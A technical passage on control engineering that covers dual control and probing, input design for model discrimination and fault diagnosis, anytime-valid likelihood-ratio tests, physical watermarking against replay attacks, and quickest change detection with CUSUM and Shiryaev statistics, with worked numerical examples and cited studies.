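| 3 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 2.44 | 1.3 |

With only one later stage, no probe reduces the total loss, because it always lowers the later loss by less than the u² it adds. For a small probe the reduction is only slightly less than u², so two later stages together reduce the loss by nearly twice what the probe adds. The probe's sign doesn't matter here, because b is equally likely to be positive or negative.

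The table counts only the information from the first action. Later actions are informative too, so the true gains are somewhat larger when there is more than one later stage. Finding the exact optimum then requires dynamic programming. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, did this numerically for the same model over an infinite horizon, with a loss that penalises the distance between the input and the unknown parameter. They simplified the noise to two possible values and used a grid of 9,801 beliefs. The best action was noticeably larger than the non-probing one when the mean was small and the variance large. The two actions gradually converged as the variance fell or the mean moved away from zero.

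### When information has no value

An action has a dual effect if it can change the uncertainty of later estimates as well as the state. The action in the example has a dual effect because the variance formula contains u². In a linear system with known parameters and Gaussian noise, actions have no dual effect. The controller may be unsure of the state, but that uncertainty is the same whatever the inputs, so an engineer can calculate it in advance. If the cost is also quadratic, certainty equivalence is exactly optimal, and a probe would add to the cost without reducing uncertainty.

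The way a system is measured can also create a dual effect. In Rantzer's example, an antenna should point at a target, but the signal strength shows only the size of the pointing error, not its direction. The controller has to move the antenna and check whether the signal gets stronger, even though the move may be in the wrong direction. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) makes the general point that a dual effect arises whenever the control affects the uncertainty of the estimates, including through noise that depends on the state.

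A dual effect makes probing possible but doesn't guarantee that it is worthwhile. For linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence can be optimal even when there is a dual effect on the covariance of the estimates. Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in the 1970s that it is optimal if and only if there is no such effect, but Derpich and Yüksel found a subtle error in the "only if" half and gave a counterexample. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) recounts this history and shows how an action can reduce uncertainty without lowering the expected cost. Suppose the expected later cost is m² + λP. A measurement reduces P, but it also makes the future value of m more variable, which raises the average of m² by the same amount. At λ = 1 the two effects cancel, so the certainty-equivalent action is still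 the best. Probing is worthwhile when λ is above 1, while it is better to avoid information when λ is below 1.

### Approximate dual controllers

Heirung and Mesbah divide the practical methods into implicit and explicit ones. Implicit methods approximate the dynamic programme and are meant to derive the value of information from the task. Explicit methods replace that programme with an easier control problem and add some form of probing, and the designer usually has to supply the value of information.

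Tse and Bar-Shalom's lookahead, from the early 1970s, is an implicit method. For each candidate action, it predicts the next state and plans the rest of the horizon as if the estimates were correct. It then calculates how uncertain the estimates would be along that plan, and uses a second-order expansion around the plan to approximate how much this uncertainty would add to the cost. The controller searches for the action with the lowest total cost, applies it, takes a new measurement and starts again. Because the uncertainty along the plan depends on the candidate action, the total includes an estimate of what the action will reveal.

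*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) splits this total into three parts. The deterministic part is the cost along the plan. The caution term covers uncertainty that the current action cannot reduce but can make more or less costly, and the probing term covers the uncertainty that will remain when later decisions are made. In one example with an unknown gain, the caution term rose with the size of the first action and the probing term fell. The deterministic part alone was lowest at a first action of 2.53, but the sum was lowest at 1.33, because caution outweighed the benefit of learning.

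An information term is a simpler, explicit solution. The designer adds a penalty on future uncertainty to the immediate cost. In the worked example this could be λ times the variance after the measurement, so that the controller minimises

2 + u² + λ/(1 + u²).

It will then choose 0 for any λ up to 1, and an action of size 1 for λ = 4. This calculation doesn't determine how large λ should be, but λ should be larger with ten stages left than with two. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) allows several such objectives, including persistent excitation, Fisher information (another name for the information matrix) and the predicted covariance, subject to constraints on the states and inputs.

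Some designs tie the probing more closely to the task. In *Dual Control of Exploration and Exploitation for Auto-Optimisation Control with Active Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider systems whose best operating point is unknown, such as a solar installation that should deliver maximum power as conditions change. They run several estimators side by side and measure uncertainty by the spread of the estimates. The controller acts to reduce both this spread and the distance to the estimated best point, so it probes more when the estimates differ more and needs no preset dither. In *Sequential learning and control*, Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023) explore first and control afterwards. Their method explores by applying sinusoids, with amplitudes optimised for the controller that will follow and a bound computed in advance on the uncertainty that will remain. The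 deliberate probing stops when the exploration phase ends.

Another way to include learning is to use a predictive controller, which plans a sequence of inputs at every step but applies only the first. Heirung, Ydstie and Foss study systems whose output depends on a fixed number of past inputs, so the controller can calculate from the planned inputs alone how the covariance of the estimates will shrink. It adds the resulting uncertainty in the output to the predicted loss. In a simulation with two unknown parameters and a noise variance of 1, the controller began with a small input because the initial uncertainty was very large, then probed, and had both estimates close to the truth after three steps. Each planning problem took an average of 0.43 seconds to solve on a laptop.

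This forecast lets the covariance shrink but holds the estimate at its current value throughout the plan. In the worked example, the estimate starts at 0, so the predicted loss is lowest when every planned input is 0, and the controller never leaves turn-off. The forecast omits the benefit of the first probe, which, as calculated above, comes entirely from later changes in the estimate. The simulated controller didn't have this problem because it started from estimates of 1.5 and 0.5.

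### What the approximations gain

Tse tested the lookahead on a simulated system with three state variables and six unknown parameters. The controller had 20 steps to bring one of the state variables to a target value, with a small penalty for control effort. Tse ran each method on the same 20 noise sequences.

| | Parameters known | Certainty equivalence | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 6 | 114 | 14 |
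| Highest cost in 20 runs | 20 | 458 | 53 |
| Control effort before the final stage | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Computing time per run | 3 s | 6 s | 45 s |

The lookahead controller used more than twice as much effort before the final stage as the certainty-equivalent controller, but it avoided most of the loss from not knowing the parameters. The certainty-equivalent average comes from only 20 runs and has a standard error of about 31, so the difference of 100 is unlikely to be due to chance. However, all the runs had the same true parameters.

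A harder version of the task, in which all three state variables had to reach target values, raised the lookahead controller's average cost to 28. The certainty-equivalent controller's average fell slightly, to 104. Tse attributes this drop to the larger inputs that the harder task required in the second half of the run, which happened to improve the controller's estimates. He calls this accidental learning, and it also explains why controllers that never plan to learn can do well for long periods.

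Bar-Shalom and Tse found a much less consistent advantage in seven two-stage problems with one unknown gain, each simulated 10,000 times. In the case with a prior mean of zero, certainty equivalence and three other methods chose a first action of 0 and had an average loss of 24.10. The lookahead controller chose 2.40 and had an average loss of 18.70, and the best possible was 17.60. The four methods' choice of 0 is turn-off again, but here one later stage was enough to justify a probe, because a constant push would otherwise have carried the system about 6 units from its target by the end.

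In the other six cases, the lookahead controller did slightly worse than a cautious controller that re-planned after each measurement without anticipating any learning. In one of them it also did worse than certainty equivalence, choosing a first action of 0.08 when the best was 0.85. Bar-Shalom and Tse suspected that the short horizon favoured the simpler method, and concluded that none of the algorithms was best overall. The evidence suggests that the approximations help a great deal when ordinary operation yields little information and much depends on the missing knowledge. Otherwise, approximation errors can outweigh the benefit of learning.

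Few of these controllers have reached industry. Heirung and colleagues cite one of the first in process control, which Allison and colleagues built in 1995 to control the motor load of a machine that grinds wood chips into pulp. It relied on several simplifications, but it identified changes in the gain better and prevented turn-off.

### Does an optimal controller keep testing its model?

A controller that values information correctly will probe whenever the expected benefit of a probe outweighs its drawbacks, but this may not keep its model falsifiable. The controller calculates that benefit from its own belief. If it treats the parameters as constant, the calculated benefit shrinks as its estimates become more precise.

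If b in the worked example is close to 1 and the controller has run for 1,000 steps with inputs near 1, the variance of its belief is about 0.001. Raising a single input by 0.1 would then add about 0.01 to the control cost, while the extra information would reduce the total cost of all later stages by at most 0.0002. Probing is therefore not worthwhile under these assumptions. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) cites a proof that, in linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence comes close to the lowest achievable regret once the parameter uncertainty is small enough for certainty equivalence to stabilise the system. Regret is the performance lost compared with a policy that knows the true model.

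The belief can be narrow and still wrong. Suppose the true system is y = 0.5 + 0.5·u + e, but the controller's model class has no constant offset. Its estimate of b will settle near 1, because the true system and the model both give an average output of 1 at an input of 1. The controller hits its target, and its forecasts at that input are as accurate as possible. But at an input of 3, the model predicts an output of 3, while the true average is 2.

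Data collected while the estimate was still settling contain some evidence of the offset, but a controller that estimates only b has to treat that evidence as noise. Alternating the input between 0.9 and 1.1 would expose the error in about 5,500 steps, by the earlier standard of a likelihood ratio of 1,000, just as a dither of 0.1 did for models A and B. The dual controller calculates no benefit from this at any horizon, because its prior gives the offset a probability of zero.

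Adding more models to the class helps with errors that somebody has anticipated. Heirung and Mesbah point out that classical dual control assumes a single model structure with unknown parameters, and propose including rival structures and choosing inputs that separate their predictions. In a simulation with two candidate models, one stable and one unstable, their controller achieved almost the same average cost as the dynamic programme and computed its inputs several orders of magnitude faster. However, the true system was one of the two candidates, and the objective of such a controller still does not reward probing for a third.

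A prior that allows for change gives the controller a lasting reason to probe. If b can change a little at every step, its variance no longer shrinks to zero, so new information always has some value. In the running example with the gain of 0.5, the belief would spread out along the line through models A and B until correcting the gain justified a probe. The amount of probing justified depends on the assumed rate of change. Rantzer's controller does something similar by discounting old data. It adds an exploration signal in the input direction that has varied least in the recent record. The signal's size is proportional to the state's, so exploration continues as long as disturbances keep moving the system.

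Allowing for change can also make the model harder to refute. In the system with the hidden offset, an operator might raise the target from 1 to 3. The controller would eventually find the right input, 5, and its estimate of b would fall from 1 to 0.6. If the controller's prior allows b to drift, the fall looks like ordinary drift rather than evidence against the model. The same data would soon be hard to explain if the model required b to be constant.

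Even with a correct prior for change, the controller learns only what its own task rewards. Heirung and Mesbah describe this as an advantage, since the controller doesn't waste effort on details that don't affect its performance, but for a verifier it is a serious limitation. In the running example, acting on model A when B is true raises the deployed policy's loss by about 2%, so a dual controller for that loss can gain no more than this by discovering the error. The emergency policy would be unstable under B, but the controller's calculation doesn't include this unless the designer adds a possible switch to that policy to the planned future, with a probability and a loss.

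## Probes designed to refute a model

A verifier judging the emergency policy only needs to know whether model A is wrong in a way that would make the policy unstable, as it would be under model B, and doesn't need exact values of a and b. Estimating both parameters takes data that vary in every direction. To refute a model, an operator needs only an input for which the model and its rivals predict different outputs. Cheong and Manchester (2013) note in *Input Design for Model Discrimination and Fault Detection via Convex Relaxation* that a finite list of rivals is in some ways more limiting than a continuous range of parameters. But the models on a list can differ in order and structure. Such a list suits fault detection because engineers often know how each component is likely to fail.

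### Separating inputs

Start the running system at y = 0, where a has no effect on the next output. Suppose that the noise can take any value between −1 and 1 but never leaves that range. For a positive input u, the next output then lies

under model A (b = 1) between u − 1 and u + 1

under model B (b = 1.5) between 1.5·u − 1 and 1.5·u + 1.

These ranges don't overlap if 1.5·u − 1 > u + 1, which means u > 4. A single measurement then rules out at least one of the two models, whatever the noise was. Control engineers call such an input separating.

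For an input of 3, the models predict outputs of 2 to 4 and 3.5 to 5.5, so an output between 3.5 and 4 fits both. Repeating the experiment from y = 0 doesn't guarantee that either model will be refuted, because the noise could put the output in the overlap every time. The same threshold applies to dither d(t) added to the deployed policy. The models' predictions then differ by 0.5·d(t), so dither that stays below 4 in size can't guarantee refutation, however long it continues.

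If the noise is random, this worst case soon becomes very unlikely as the probe is repeated. With independent noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, an input of 3 puts the output in the overlap a quarter of the time, so the chance that ten repetitions fail to rule out either model is about one in a million. With Gaussian noise, any output is possible under either model, so no input separates them completely. With an input of 4 and noise of variance 1, an observer who picks the likelier model would still be wrong 16% of the time. But repeating even a weak probe makes the error probability as small as the operators like.

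### Active model discrimination

For a system with several states, the designer has to choose a whole sequence of inputs. Ding, Harirchi and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles*, state the problem as follows:

minimise J(u) over the allowed input sequences u, such that for every pair of models and every possible value of the uncertain quantities, the two output sequences differ by at least ε at some time.

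J is the penalty on the input, such as its largest value. The uncertain quantities are the starting state, the noise and any inputs that others control, all within known bounds. For each candidate input, an inner optimisation finds the uncertain values that bring the two output sequences closest together. The candidate passes if the sequences still differ by at least ε. Ding and colleagues replace this inner problem with its optimality conditions, which turns the task into a mixed-integer programme that standard software can solve.

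In this exact form, the time at which the models' outputs separate may depend on the uncertain values. For example, if another driver might react early or late, the outputs may separate early in one case and late in the other. An older, conservative form requires the outputs to differ at one fixed time for all uncertain values. It is much easier to solve, but it needs larger inputs and sometimes has no solution. In a small example with five models and two steps, the smallest input had a total size of 0.074 in the exact form and 1.359 in the conservative form. When Ding and colleagues tightened the input limit from 2 to 0.5, the conservative form no longer had a solution, while the exact solution stayed the same.

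Their main application is a simulated car that must infer another driver's intention. At an intersection, an inattentive driver keeps a roughly steady speed, a cautious one brakes to a stop, and a malicious one tries to match the simulated car's speed and cause a collision. The simulated car measures only the other car's speed, and the design must make the predicted speeds differ by at least 0.25 m/s. In a second scenario, the simulated car nudges towards another lane to test whether the driver there will yield. The table compares designs that minimise the largest input.

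| | Exact | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection: largest input (m/s²) | 1.80 | 6.56 |
| Intersection: computing time | 100 s | 3.4 s |
| Lane change: largest input | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Lane change: computing time | 140 s | 2.7 s |

At the intersection, both designs slow the car down. The conservative one brakes at 6.56 m/s², close to the car's limit of 7.85, which other drivers would be unlikely to find gentle. In the lane change, the conservative design needs the maximum sideways speed for the whole manoeuvre, which Ding and colleagues call very aggressive and dangerous. The long computing times matter less because the car can store the input in advance. While driving, it applies the stored input and rules out each intention that is inconsistent with the other car's measured speed. This identified the intention correctly in the simulations. But the guarantee depends on the three driver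 models, which are simple feedback rules with hand-tuned gains and a small allowance for other behaviour.

### Active fault diagnosis

Engineers have long used such probes to find faults. Active fault diagnosis adds a test signal to routine operation, preferably one that hardly disturbs the useful output. Khandelwal, Weiland and Khalate (2017), in *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems*, trace the active methods back to 1989. Their method is for devices, such as piezoelectric actuators, that cannot apply an input and measure a response at the same time. The device therefore applies the test signal first and measures afterwards. For each fault model, the algorithm calculates the residual, the part of the response that the model cannot explain from any starting state. The designer chooses the input of fixed energy that maximizes the smallest residual among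 the wrong models. If even this input leaves a residual of zero for some wrong model, the diagnosis is infeasible with that experiment.

Methods with guarantees have to calculate the set of outputs that each model allows. According to *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the first such methods used general polytopes, which become numerically unreliable when separating several sets in more than about ten dimensions. Zonotopes, which are polytopes symmetric about their centre, solved that problem, but the computing time still grew exponentially with the size of the system, the number of faults and the length of the input. Newer methods use observers, which correct the predicted sets after each measurement. They look for inputs that move the sets' centres apart step by step instead of requiring full separation at once. How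 quickly the sets separate depends on both the observer's correction gain and the input, so Xu and colleagues choose the two together.

Methods that treat noise as random minimise the probability of a wrong diagnosis, but this probability is also hard to calculate. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* cites an earlier calculation that took 7.5 hours for three candidate models and three possible inputs. Its algorithm instead minimises an upper bound on the probability. The bound is a sum over all pairs of models, where each term is a measure of how much the two models' predicted outputs overlap, multiplied by the square root of the product of their current probabilities.

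Using those probabilities reduced the number of measurements needed in a simulation with five candidate models and 1,000 runs per method. Under limits on the size and rate of change of the input, the algorithm needed a median of 78 measurements to reach 98% confidence, compared with 119 for an input sequence fixed in advance. Three of the models had a high resonance frequency and two had a low one, and the fixed sequence spent about 100 steps testing one group before testing the other. An older online method, which did not use the probabilities, often failed to reach a decision within the limit of 400 measurements because it kept selecting inputs to separate all five models after the data had made some of them very unlikely.

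### Why the test stays valid

A probe that depends on earlier results may seem to bias the test. For the likelihood ratio it doesn't. Let the policy choose each u(t) by any rule π that uses the past record and perhaps random numbers. Under model A, the probability density of the whole record is the product over all steps of

π(u(t) | past) · p_A(y(t+1) | past, u(t)).

Under model B, the factor π is the same and only p_A changes to p_B. In the ratio of the two densities the action rule therefore cancels, leaving

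L(T) = the product over t of p_B(y(t+1) | past, u(t)) / p_A(y(t+1) | past, u(t)).

If A is true, the expected value of each new factor, given the past and the chosen action, is the integral of (p_B/p_A)·p_A over all possible outputs, which simplifies to the integral of p_B and so equals 1. L therefore behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler can choose each bet and when to stop, but the bets remain fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor that rejects A when L reaches 1,000 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most one in a thousand, even if it doubles the dither whenever A begins to look doubtful.

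An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the tested hypothesis, and a running product like L is an e-process. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that tests based on e-values are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs that clinical researchers have used for decades to change a trial while it is running. The analyst may use all earlier data to choose each factor, so a monitor can re-estimate the rival before every step instead of fixing B in advance.

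The argument has two conditions that are easy to break in practice. First, whoever chooses the action must know nothing about the coming noise beyond what is in the record. If an operator sees a gust of wind coming and postpones the probe, the noise during the remaining probes no longer has the distribution that the model assumes. Second, the tested hypothesis must be a single, fully specified model, or each factor must have an expected value of at most 1 under every model in the hypothesis. Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, simulated a violation of this second condition. They tested the hypothesis that a set of changes to an online product has an effect above some practical threshold, in any direction. A likelihood ratio that always bet along the latest estimated direction led to false rejections in 19.6% of runs, although its nominal limit was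 5%. Brannath and Fischer mention a general remedy, which is to use as the denominator the largest density that any model in the tested set gives to the data.

A test must have power as well as validity to be useful. The ratio stays at 1 under the plain policy, so the test's power depends entirely on which actions are taken.

### Chernoff's rule

Herman Chernoff gave the standard rule for choosing probes designed to refute a model in his 1959 paper *Sequential Design of Experiments*, reprinted as Chernoff (1992). With one model and one rival, the rule is to choose the experiment with the highest information rate. With several rivals, a single experiment may distinguish the model from some but not others. Chernoff's procedure therefore takes the model that currently fits best and picks experiments at random, with probabilities that maximise the information rate against its least distinguishable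 rival.

For example, suppose a system without memory has the deployed model M, y = u + e, where e is Gaussian noise with variance 1. Rival P, y = 0.5 + 0.5·u + e, is the hidden-offset system from the discussion of dual control. Rival Q is y = 0.5 + 1.5·u + e. The only allowed inputs are −1 and 1. The table gives the information rates in nats per step.

| Input | M and P | M and Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
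| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An operator who always applied 1 would never find out that P was true, and one who always applied −1 would never find out that Q was. While M fits best, Chernoff's procedure chooses between the two inputs with equal probability. This yields an average of 0.25 nats of evidence per step against each rival, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 1,000 over either one takes roughly 28 steps. If the data start to favour P, the procedure applies only −1, because that input yields 0.5 nats per step against both M and Q.

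As the tolerated error probability goes to zero, no procedure needs fewer steps on average than Chernoff's, to leading order. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) summarises this result for two hypotheses. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extends it to infinitely many possible states, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates Chernoff's bound in terms of KL divergences. The result is of little use for tests that must decide after a few observations.

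The original proof also assumed that every experiment distinguishes every pair of hypotheses. The example violates this assumption because each input fails to distinguish one pair. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) removes the assumption by occasionally choosing an experiment uniformly at random, regardless of which hypothesis currently fits best. Like dither, these random choices prevent an early wrong guess from determining all the data the operator sees.

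Chernoff's rule ignores any penalty for running an experiment. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) applies it to a problem that penalizes every sensor reading, and finds that it always reads all the sensors. In the running example the information rate is 0.125·d², so the rule would always choose the largest dither allowed.

### Secret dither against falsified readings

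A probe can also test whether the sensor readings are real. In a replay attack, an intruder records a system's readings in steady state and later plays them back to the operators while driving the system into a dangerous state. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) explains that researchers took up this threat after Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The replayed readings have the same statistics as normal ones, so ordinary detectors accept them.

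The defence is to add secret random dither to the input, a method control engineers call physical watermarking. Real readings respond to the current dither, while replayed readings contain only the response to old dither. In the running example under model A, r(t), the part of the output that the old closed loop doesn't explain, equals d(t) + e(t) when the readings are real. During a replay, r(t) is the sum of the dither and noise from the time of the recording, both unrelated to the d(t) in today's log.

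With dither of 0.3, this difference provides about 0.047 nats per step, so the monitor can reject the hypothesis that the readings are genuine at a ratio of 1,000 after about 150 steps. Without dither, it would never detect the replay. Detecting model B took about 610 steps, because B changes the response to the dither by only half its size, whereas a replay removes the response entirely.

The dither must stay secret, because an intruder who knew it and had a good model could calculate the expected response and add it to the false readings. For such cases, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues consider having the operators also keep changing the system's dynamics. Like any other dither, the watermark disturbs normal operation. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, treat its design as a trade-off between control performance and detection. They assume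 that the operators have to estimate the system's parameters during operation, and prove that their watermark converges to the optimal one. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, pair the watermark with a running-sum test.

### Rivals nobody thought of

A designed probe can detect only errors that change the response to it. An input of 4.1 from y = 0 separates b = 1 from b = 1.5 under bounded noise, but it doesn't test a. If the true values were a = 1.25 and b = 1, the output would be exactly what model A predicts.

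The result can also be misleading when none of the listed models is correct. Suppose b is really 1.2 and the noise is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. After an input of 4.1, the output fits only model A 59% of the time, only model B 38.5% of the time, and neither 2.5% of the time. Only the last case shows that the list is incomplete. Because separating inputs leave at most one listed model that fits the output, a wrong model that remains can look well established.

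Cheong and Manchester describe two decision rules. One selects the best-fitting model, so it always returns a model from the list. The other tests each model separately and rejects it if its residuals are too large, so it can reject the whole list. A residual test doesn't require a specific rival model, but it is much slower. In the running example with dither of 0.3, if model B were true, the variance of A's residuals would be only 2.25% higher. A monitor that used only this variance would need about 55,000 steps to reject A, compared with 610 for one that tested A against B. Re-estimating the rival from past data is a compromise, since it requires specifying only a class of rivals.

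A designer who can't specify the rival model can plan for the one that is hardest to detect. If A is true, the information rate against any model whose parameters are as far from A's as B's are is half the squared distance times the variation in that model's direction. The rate is therefore lowest in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, which is also the measure of persistent excitation. With dither of 0.1, the lowest rate and the rate against B are both about 0.00125 nats per step. Feedback has made B almost the hardest rival to detect at that distance. Rejecting a rival in the most favourable direction would take about 26 steps, compared with 5,500 for B.

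Yu and colleagues study the same worst case in online experiments. They prove that no test can guarantee any growth of evidence if the effects of interest overlap completely with nuisance effects in some direction. Otherwise, for a fixed total amount of information, the best design spreads the information evenly over all directions. In their theory, adapting the design to the data cannot improve the worst case, because it only moves information from one direction to another. In their simulations, the even design stopped after an average of 1.4 batches, compared with 5.4 for a valid test whose design followed the latest estimate. Adaptation helped in the simulated fault diagnosis above because the data could eliminate whole groups of listed models, and there are no comparable groups to eliminate when the error may lie in any direction.

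Even for a worst-case design, the designer must specify the smallest error worth detecting. With bounded noise, distinguishing b = 1 from b = 1.01 would take an input above 200, and closer rivals would take even larger inputs. The designer must also specify a model class, because no design can cover every conceivable rival. For any finite set of test inputs, some function agrees with the model on all of them and differs elsewhere.

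The even spread over a and b, for example, protects only against other linear models. It does not protect against the actuator described earlier, which cannot deliver an input above 3. Testing for this requires adding the saturating actuator to the list of alternative models and then commanding an input above 3. With noise between −1 and 1, the input would have to exceed 5 to guarantee that the result rules out one of the two models. The emergency policy would command an input that large only at a deviation of more than 3.1.

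## Detecting a change in the world while doing the job

The likelihood-ratio test described earlier compares two models over the whole record, which suits a model that was wrong from the beginning. But a deployed model may be right for months and then become wrong at an unknown time, when a valve wears or customers change their habits. The longer the model was right, the longer this test takes to detect the change. Suppose the system in the running example behaves like model A up to some step and like model B from then on. With dither of 0.3, the logarithm of the ratio falls by about 0.011 per step while A is true. After 10,000 such steps it is near −112, and once the system switches to B, it needs another 10,000 steps to get back to zero.

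### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. The monitor keeps a single number W, which starts at 0. After each observation it adds ℓ, the log-likelihood ratio of that observation alone, and replaces any negative result with 0:

W(t+1) = max(W(t) + ℓ(t+1), 0).

It raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold. In the running example ℓ is 0.5·d·(r − 1.25·d), as before, where d is the dither and r is the part of the output that the old closed loop doesn't explain. Three steps might go like this:

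- d = 0.4 and r = 1.6 give ℓ = 0.22, so W rises from 0 to 0.22.
- d = −0.3 and r = 0.5 give ℓ = −0.13, so W falls to 0.09.
- d = 0.2 and r = −1 give ℓ = −0.125. The sum is negative, so W returns to 0.

While A is true, ℓ is negative on average and W stays near zero. After the change, ℓ is positive on average and W climbs. W always equals the largest total of ℓ from any starting date up to the present, or zero if every such total is negative. The monitor therefore tests every possible change date at once.

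The resets weaken the earlier guarantee against false alarms. W restarts repeatedly, so noise alone will eventually push it over any threshold. Designers therefore specify γ, the average number of steps until a false alarm.

### Adding up the possible dates

The Shiryaev statistic adds up the evidence for all possible dates of the change, where CUSUM keeps only the best one. Let L be the likelihood ratio of one observation, and let ρ be the probability that the change happens at the next step if it hasn't happened yet. Then

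S(t+1) = (1 + S(t)) · L(t+1) / (1 − ρ), starting from S(0) = 0.

The 1 adds the newest possible date for the change, and L updates the weight of every date. Dividing by 1 − ρ accounts for the shrinking prior chance that the change is still to come. Multiplying S by ρ gives the odds that the change has already happened.

If ρ is unknown, the designer can set it to zero, which gives the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, R(t+1) = (1 + R(t))·L(t+1). While A is true, L averages 1 given the past, so R grows by 1 per step on average. R's average value at a false alarm therefore equals the average number of steps until that alarm. If the alarm goes off when R reaches γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ steps.

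CUSUM has the same guarantee with a threshold of ln γ. When W is positive, e^W is the largest term in the sum R, so W cannot reach ln γ before R reaches γ. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023) uses this argument for a system whose operator also chooses the actions. The guarantee holds for any rule that chooses them from past data.

### What determines the delay

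After the change, W rises on average by the information rate I of the policy in use, and it has to reach about ln γ. So

average delay ≈ ln γ / I.

For large γ, no detector has a shorter worst-case delay to leading order. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) plots this linear dependence on ln γ for both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay, but the other two statistics are faster for many change times at the same false-alarm rate.

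If the operators accept one false alarm per million steps, ln γ is 13.8. The formula then gives a delay of about 1,200 steps with dither of 0.3 and 11,000 with dither of 0.1. The estimate for 0.3 is somewhat pessimistic, because each observation provides so little evidence that a threshold of about 9.3 would keep false alarms that rare and shorten the delay to about 740 steps.

The choice of policy affects the detection delay much more than the choice of threshold does. Raising the threshold to make false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 200 steps to the delay at a dither of 0.3, whereas a policy that cuts the information rate to a tenth makes the delay ten times as long.

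### The two-threshold rule

A system can combine detection with work by following the best policy for the old model, running a detector alongside it, and switching to the best policy for the new model when the detector raises an alarm. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the policy that earns the most may have a very low information rate. This passive detection can then be slow, and the system loses money for as long as it follows the outdated policy.

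They also define a policy that learns as fast as possible. In each state, it takes the action for which the two models' predictions of the next state have the largest KL divergence. Following it all the time would reveal the change soonest but could be expensive while the old model is still right. Their rule combines the policies, using two thresholds, B and a higher one, A, on the Shiryaev statistic S:

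- While S is at most B, follow the best policy for the old model.
- While S is between B and A, follow the most informative policy.
- Once S exceeds A, switch permanently to the best policy for the new model.

If S falls back below B, normal work resumes. Setting B equal to A gives passive detection, and setting B to zero means probing at full strength until the alarm.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated shop that decides at each step how much stock to order. Each unit ordered costs 1, each unit left over costs 5, and each unit of unmet demand incurs a penalty. At an unknown time, with a 1% chance per step, demand changes from a Poisson distribution with mean 2 to a uniform distribution with a higher mean. The detector uses only the stock level, so it cannot measure unmet demand when the shop sells out. A larger order can therefore serve as a probe, because the extra stock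 allows the detector to register unusually high demand.

The table gives the average discounted cost over 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps. The oracle is given the date of the change, and the hidden-state planner treats the current model as an unobserved part of the state.

| | Capacity 20, penalty 100 | Capacity 20, penalty 300 | Capacity 10, penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4,057 | 4,277 | 2,336 |
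| Two thresholds | 4,579 | 5,238 | 2,515 |
| Hidden-state planner | 4,688 | 5,325 | 2,677 |
| Passive detection | 4,980 | 5,884 | 2,619 |
| Random actions | 16,489 | 38,821 | 7,861 |
| Information rate, normal policy | 2.56 | 3.24 | 1.17 |
| Highest information rate | 8.45 | 8.45 | 1.72 |

With a capacity of 20 and a penalty of 100, passive detection had a total cost 923 higher than the oracle's because it did not know the date of the change. The two-threshold rule removed 43% of that excess. Its total cost was 8% below that of passive detection, compared with 4% below at a capacity of 10. The normal policy's information rate was 30% of the highest rate at a capacity of 20 and 68% at a capacity of 10, and Banerjee and colleagues expect the rule to help only when the normal rate is far below the highest. They also expect little benefit when losses after the change count for less than losses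 before it, as under heavy discounting. The random policy, which probes without regard to cost, had a far higher cost than all the others.

These conditions favour the rule. Banerjee and colleagues tuned the thresholds of both detection methods for the lowest cost, and even normal work provided 2.56 nats per step, more than 200 times the rate in the running example with a dither of 0.3.

The rule also requires the new model to be known in advance, both to calculate S and to choose the informative actions. For cases where the new model is unknown, Banerjee and colleagues propose, but did not test, a version that calculates S for the best-fitting alternative that differs from the old model by at least a set amount. The probing policy would maximise the smallest KL divergence over all such alternatives.

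Another difficulty is that the rule relies on normal work to reveal the first sign of a change. If A is changing to B under the plain policy, a two-threshold rule based on CUSUM will never start to probe, because every ℓ is zero and W never moves. The Shiryaev statistic does rise, but only with time. With an assumed rate of change of ρ = 0.01, the odds of a change pass one to one after 69 steps, whatever the data. The rule would then probe, find that A still holds, go back to work and probe again later, in effect on a timetable set by ρ.

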